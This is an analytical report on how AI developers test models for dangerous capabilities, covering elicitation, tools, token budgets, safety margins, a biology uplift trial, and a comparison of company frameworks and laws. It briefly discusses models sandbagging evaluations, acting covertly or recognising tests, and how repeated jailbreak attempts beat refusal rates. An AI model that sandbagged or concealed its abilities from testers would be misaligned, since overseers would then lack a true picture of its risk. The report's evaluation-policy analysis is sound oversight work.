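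Developers can afford thousands of attempts at some tasks. The UK institute paid roughly $10 a run for cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at that price 3,000 attempts would cost about $30,000. Experiments with human participants are far too expensive to repeat on that scale. Evaluators can sometimes extrapolate instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a harmful response, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the risk of harmful responses across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

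Evaluators also need a suitable way to calculate the margin of error. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report on a product that could browse the web and run code, warns that its confidence intervals may be too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. OpenAI calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts. If a model fails all 60 attempts, every resample contains only failures, and the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

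### Why more attempts can't replace a missing tool

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If an attack requires a browser and the agent doesn't have one, all 60 attempts will fail for the same reason. Those failures give a precise estimate for an agent without a browser but no information about an agent with one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how to certify that AI agents rarely cause harm, lists a hidden cause shared by all attempts as one thing that can invalidate a run of failures.

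An example shows how little repetition helps. Suppose an evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. If it has the ability, there is a 20% chance that the test lacks something essential and every attempt fails. If the test lacks nothing essential, each attempt by a model with the ability has a 10% chance of success. After 10 failures, the probability that the model has the ability is 32%. After 60 failures it is 17%, and after 6,000 it is still 17%.

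The evaluator can reduce that remaining doubt only by changing the set-up. Ten attempts with each of six combinations of scaffold and tools may therefore be more informative than 60 attempts with one.

### Setting the margin and the date of the next test

A safety margin has to allow for both measurement error and later improvements. In its 2024 protocol, METR tells developers to adjust the measured score for any extra training or elicitation that could follow their decision, then compare the result with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision, so a developer that plans to release the weights has to allow for all the fine-tuning other people might do.

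Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model scores 25%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 33%. The developer expects better scaffolds and larger token budgets to add up to 10 points in six months and 20 points in a year. Adding these gains to the upper end gives 43% at six months and 53% at one year. The developer could therefore justify releasing the model if it plans to test again within six months, but not if it plans to wait a year.

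Estimating future gains is the hardest part. Evaluators can base the estimate on how much earlier models improved after release, or on how quickly the score is still rising with the token budget. They also have to consider advantages they can't reproduce. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may have a private database of software flaws that would make its fine-tuning better than the evaluators'. They suggest setting the threshold cautiously enough that such an improvement wouldn't make the model dangerous. This makes sense for modest gains, but a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's with the Project Naptime scaffold would exceed almost any margin.

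METR proposed a very cautious threshold of one hour. If a model's score on METR's protocol corresponded to tasks that take a human less than that, METR thought using or releasing the model was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective training computation. Leading models are now far past that threshold. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, although that estimate used a somewhat different measure.

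Company policies have been vaguer. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its standard safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy didn't define this distance, so an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had misjudged it.

A margin also works only if an easier ability appears before the dangerous one, as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model may acquire both at the same time, for instance because a single improvement in elicitation brings out both. More frequent testing helps if the gap between them is small, but not if they appear together.

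Developers therefore need to retest after certain events as well as on a fixed schedule. These events include adding a new tool, raising the token limit, and someone outside the company making a comparable model much more capable. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching agent benchmark leaderboards for signs of the last of these. Google DeepMind has assumed that if one model stays below an alert threshold, so will the models the company develops before the next regular test. The reviewers of its safety case object that the company is deliberately improving some of the abilities being tested, because they make its products more useful. They want each safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

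### When written tests overstate the danger

AI models now outscore experts on several written tests of laboratory biology, but the laboratory trial that CSIS cited suggests that such scores can overstate the danger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

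Four people with AI access succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% grew the cells, against 55% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

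The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much these chatbots could help an ordinary novice, but it is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The team had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% to succeed with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result also applies only to the version of AI that the participants had. They got four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though some tasks required them to judge the condition of cells by eye. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, but this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Hong and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case, or what novices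 could do with extra scaffolding, specialist biology models or automated laboratory equipment. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. The work would have been harder without these advantages.

A developer could reasonably have used this trial to argue that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave an untrained person only modest help in the laboratory. The developer would need another trial to make the same argument about a current agent with a literature search tool and biological design software.

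### Does a decision need an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart see the lack of an upper bound as an objection to the whole approach, because they think more thorough testing of the same kind can't establish one. Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem either, because evaluators can't train a model on examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

One can reply that a release decision requires knowing what likely attackers could get out of the model before the next test, not an upper bound on everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this for misuse by people, since evaluators then need to consider only the abilities that humans can elicit. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues makes a similar allowance, requiring limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers and state-of-the-art elicitation for sophisticated ones.

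The reply is convincing when the model is hosted and attackers have limited resources. With open weights, "before the next test" means for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The reply also doesn't cover a misaligned system that acts on its own.

Even where the reply works in principle, Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing tests were extremely likely to overlook important threats or under-elicit the model. Outside reviewers can look for such gaps. The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months. They found serious problems with little help from the company, so the effort seems worthwhile.

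### From "cannot do it" to "cannot rule it out"

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that companies had relied, often implicitly, on low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models. In it, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicts that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In biology, companies stopped relying on these arguments before they had clear evidence that their models were dangerous.

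Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are stronger measures against theft of the model's weights and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't required them. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 did, but its policy also required them for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold for needing them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the company could not "rule out" that Opus 4 needed them.

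This reversed the burden of proof. Under a precautionary verdict, the developer adds stronger safeguards because its evidence that the model falls below the threshold is too weak. An inability argument needs that evidence to justify releasing the model with light safeguards. But Anthropic still used an inability argument for a higher threshold, because it had to show that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection.

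OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It rated the product High for biological and chemical risks, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together put a model over it. It later applied the same argument to GPT-5's reasoning model.

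Tools played a large part in the evidence. SecureBio, the non-profit that later tested gpt-oss, found that ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't benefit much from searching and combining sources, but better on tasks that did. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison is biased towards the agent because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong.

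During two other SecureBio tests, the agent malfunctioned. It stopped running its usual long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores dropped below o3's. An evaluator who saw only those results could have concluded that the new tools added nothing.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. It went further with Astra, announcing that August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't yet rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls. It based the pause on preliminary results, weeks before its final verdict.

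Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so the company could not argue that the model fell below a higher cyber threshold. OpenAI justified the release entirely by its safeguards, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers, monitoring, and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks DeepMind's safety case, argues that when a case rests mainly on safeguards, there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether. Many of the defeaters it lists would refute an inability argument but matter less to a case based mainly on safeguards.

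An argument that safeguards make a model safe has to account for repeated attempts. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests was 91.5%. If refusals were the only protection and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because classifiers check the same requests and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. Evaluators have to attack all of these layers together to find out how much lower.

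## What do developers and governments require?

Outsiders can judge an inability argument only if they know how the evaluators produced the low score. That information might appear in the developer's published safety framework, which describes in advance how the company will test its models and act on the results, or in a system card or risk report, which gives the results for particular models. Some governments now require frameworks, but developers still decide many of the test conditions.

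### What three documents promise

The table compares three documents on five test conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since July 2026) are voluntary. The third, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The entries for Anthropic's policy cover its main text, and those for the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover its rules on risk assessment.

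| Test condition | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffolding | Best scaffolds available at the time | No rule | No rule, though the top cyber tier describes a model with tools |
| Fine-tuning | Depends on attackers' access; expected if OpenAI will release the weights | No rule | No rule |
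| Version without refusals | Yes, with a negligible refusal rate | No rule | No rule |
| Inference budget | Highest-capability settings, but no figure | No rule | No rule |
| Effort matched to the attacker | Yes | No rule, though the thresholds describe attackers | No rule, though tests must address specific threats |

The *Preparedness Framework* is by far the most specific. Its tests are supposed to approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model. Tools also appear in its thresholds. The Critical cyber threshold describes a "tool-augmented model", and a model can reach the Critical biological threshold if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Testing the model alone couldn't show whether it meets either of these conditions. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it likewise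 described what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

The framework is less clear about budgets. Choosing a model's highest setting doesn't determine how many tokens an agent may use in a long run, or how many times it may restart. An evaluator could choose that setting, stop the agent after 1 million tokens and arguably still comply, although the UK institute found that some cyber tasks needed up to 50 million.

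The framework also has a gap in how it deals with theft. OpenAI matches its elicitation to the access it expects attackers to have, so it needn't fine-tune a model that it plans to keep on its own servers. It relies on security controls to prevent theft, but the framework requires the High standard of security only for models that reach the High capability threshold. If a model would reach that threshold only after fine-tuning, OpenAI could test it without fine-tuning, find it below the threshold, and protect it less well against a thief who would fine-tune it. OpenAI may protect such a model well anyway, but the framework doesn't require it to.

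OpenAI calls the result of any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But if a model stays below the indicative scores on the automated tests, OpenAI's internal committee may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. Closer investigation, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, is optional. OpenAI says that more frequent releases require tests it can repeat quickly. That is reasonable, but quick automated tests can miss a broken tool or a quiet refusal unless someone reads the transcripts. In its framework, OpenAI tells evaluators to allow for uncertainty about elicitation but doesn't specify a safety margin.

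If a model can sandbag, OpenAI plans either to use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Both are hard. OpenAI has said it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging by Astra, and setting an upper bound means estimating performance that nobody has observed.

Anthropic leaves most of this open. It says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its policy instead asks for strong arguments that the risks are low. This flexibility helps, since a rule naming the best scaffold of 2024 would be useless now. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

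For new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic considers attackers whose programme has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. It recommends that developers show that even people who steal or modify a model's weights would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could hardly show this by testing only the as-shipped version. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

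In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says that it rests mainly on trust. Elicitation in version 3.4 also rests mainly on trust. Anthropic may test its models thoroughly, but an outsider can't use the policy to show that a particular test fell short.

Microsoft, like OpenAI, bases its elicitation on the attackers in its threat models. Google DeepMind reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities in its Gemini documentation, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Separate reporting helps readers avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability, but only if the capability tests use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

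The Next Web reported a revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which may soon change the company's conditions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

### What the law adds

NIST's draft guidance on misuse gives developers a reason to consider how people could modify a model, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require them to test a modified version.

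European and Californian laws give frameworks more force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

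This penalty could discourage precise promises. If a company promises to test a helpful-only model with the best public scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt, a court could check whether it did. A broken promise to use "appropriate" methods would be much harder to prove. A regulator could set minimum test conditions itself, so that a company couldn't reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework.

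OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53, but its most specific promises about scaffolds, refusals and fine-tuning are in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI broke one of those promises, it might not violate its official SB 53 framework. This is uncertain because OpenAI also says that the two documents together describe its practices.

OpenAI's legal document covers much smaller disasters than its *Preparedness Framework*. The legal document includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident, while the framework covers the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Yet the legal document's upper two tiers for cyber and biological abilities closely follow the framework's High and Critical thresholds.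 One might expect a lower threshold for smaller disasters, because less skilled attackers could cause them and a less capable model might be enough to help.

OpenAI also says in this document that failing some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. The document doesn't specify how much elicitation a test must include before OpenAI counts a failure as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

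Its rules for judging whether a model is safe are better, because they require OpenAI to record why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A new scaffold or cheaper computing power could be such a condition. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for something similar.

Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding rules on internal deployment. The post also discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law. A similar federal law could remove California's power to fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, unless that law kept an equivalent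 duty.

### How complete are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company copying its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from established industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still under development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, it is hard to decide how large a safety margin should be.

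These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company that elicits its models' capabilities thoroughly but writes down few commitments would score badly. Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because the company replaced the scored policy in February 2026.

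The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. This is easier to spot when a company publishes its changes. Anthropic (2026) provides marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, including the three updates it made between April and May 2026. It lists no comparison for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, but links to an explanation of its reasons. Changes to thresholds matter as much as changes to tests. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so a verdict of "below the threshold" from before May 2026 may not mean the same as a later one.

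### What companies disclose about their tests

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, its reasons for deploying a model and any other decisive context. It doesn't specifically promise to name the scaffold, the version tested or the token budget.

In practice, OpenAI has sometimes disclosed a good deal. For gpt-oss, it did the fine-tuning that its framework calls for when it releases weights, and published its methods and their weaknesses. For Astra, it said that the exploit scores don't describe the public product.

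*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, treats OpenAI's promise to test versions trained for dangerous tasks as applying to its models generally. The company's 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do before releasing weights. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss meets this narrower standard, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning would reveal about a stronger hosted model.

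In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason in writing before answering. It had recorded this in an internal report and thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. That may have been right, but both techniques are simple to add, and a reader who saw only the scores could not have known they were missing.

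The same review shows how a deadline can conflict with good elicitation. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their methods. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This gives evaluators more time, but also allows more time for better scaffolds to appear between tests. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin its policy required, because it had no method for predicting that margin confidently.

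In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it wouldn't have to rely on those judgements alone.

The gap between a model's test results and the company's overall assessment was wider in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents dated one day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, in an amended filing for investors, it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

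These statements can both be true, because Anthropic's policy lets it count an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as an observed one. But someone who reads only the system card could easily miss the more worrying verdict. The example also shows that a company can act on a forecast without waiting for a model to pass a test, much as it would by applying a safety margin for future scaffolds.

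### Why companies withhold details, and who can check

Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its reasons for removing material from its risk reports. The legal duties include contractual obligations to other organisations and national security restrictions. OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten or remove details to protect safety or intellectual property.

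Some of these reasons are good, because a working jailbreak, or training data that made a model better at designing weapons, could help an attacker directly. But an attacker gains very little from learning that a company used a helpful-only model, allowed 50 million tokens and ran each task ten times. The UK institute publishes its token limits, and METR describes its scaffolds, so developers should usually be able to disclose at least that much. They could describe a sensitive fine-tuning method in general terms and let an outside reviewer see the details.

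Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers, who must have expertise in dangerous-capability evaluations, understand how these can mislead, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the risk report and comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were reasonable. This could partly make up for missing details, because a reviewer who knows which scaffold Anthropic used can say whether it was good enough without revealing its design.

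The policy's main weakness is that it requires external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that receives its risk reports, can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will work towards making external review a regular practice.

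Anthropic also plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were correct. The policy has no specific rules on tools, budgets or fine-tuning, so Anthropic could pass this check even if its evaluators had used a poor scaffold.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists some of these uncertainties among its limitations, including the possibilities that Anthropic's models are better at acting covertly than the company believes and that they recognise tests more often. thezvi reports that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A reader can accept that conclusion and still want better evidence for the next model, whose risk may be less obviously low.

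Anthropic has also proposed better ways to design and report evaluations. According to Business Standard, the company warns in a research paper from November 13, 2026, that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in a real conversation. It recommends following whole conversations, using fresh test questions, and running cyber evaluations in restricted environments with live monitoring.

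Most of these recommendations concern safeguards, but one is directly useful for elicitation. Anthropic wants developers to distinguish between observing how a model behaves and testing what caused the behaviour. For example, a system card that reported scores with and without a browser would help readers judge what might happen if someone later gave the model one.

The paper also warns that AI models used to grade other models' answers may miss harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from the same company. In biology, where evaluators often grade written advice, a system card should therefore say who or what did the grading and how often human experts agreed with the grades. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's answers or the grader's mistakes.

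Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation. He wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. A law based on this idea could require developers to give outside evaluators the model version, tools and budget that match the threat model, and to publish those conditions with the score.
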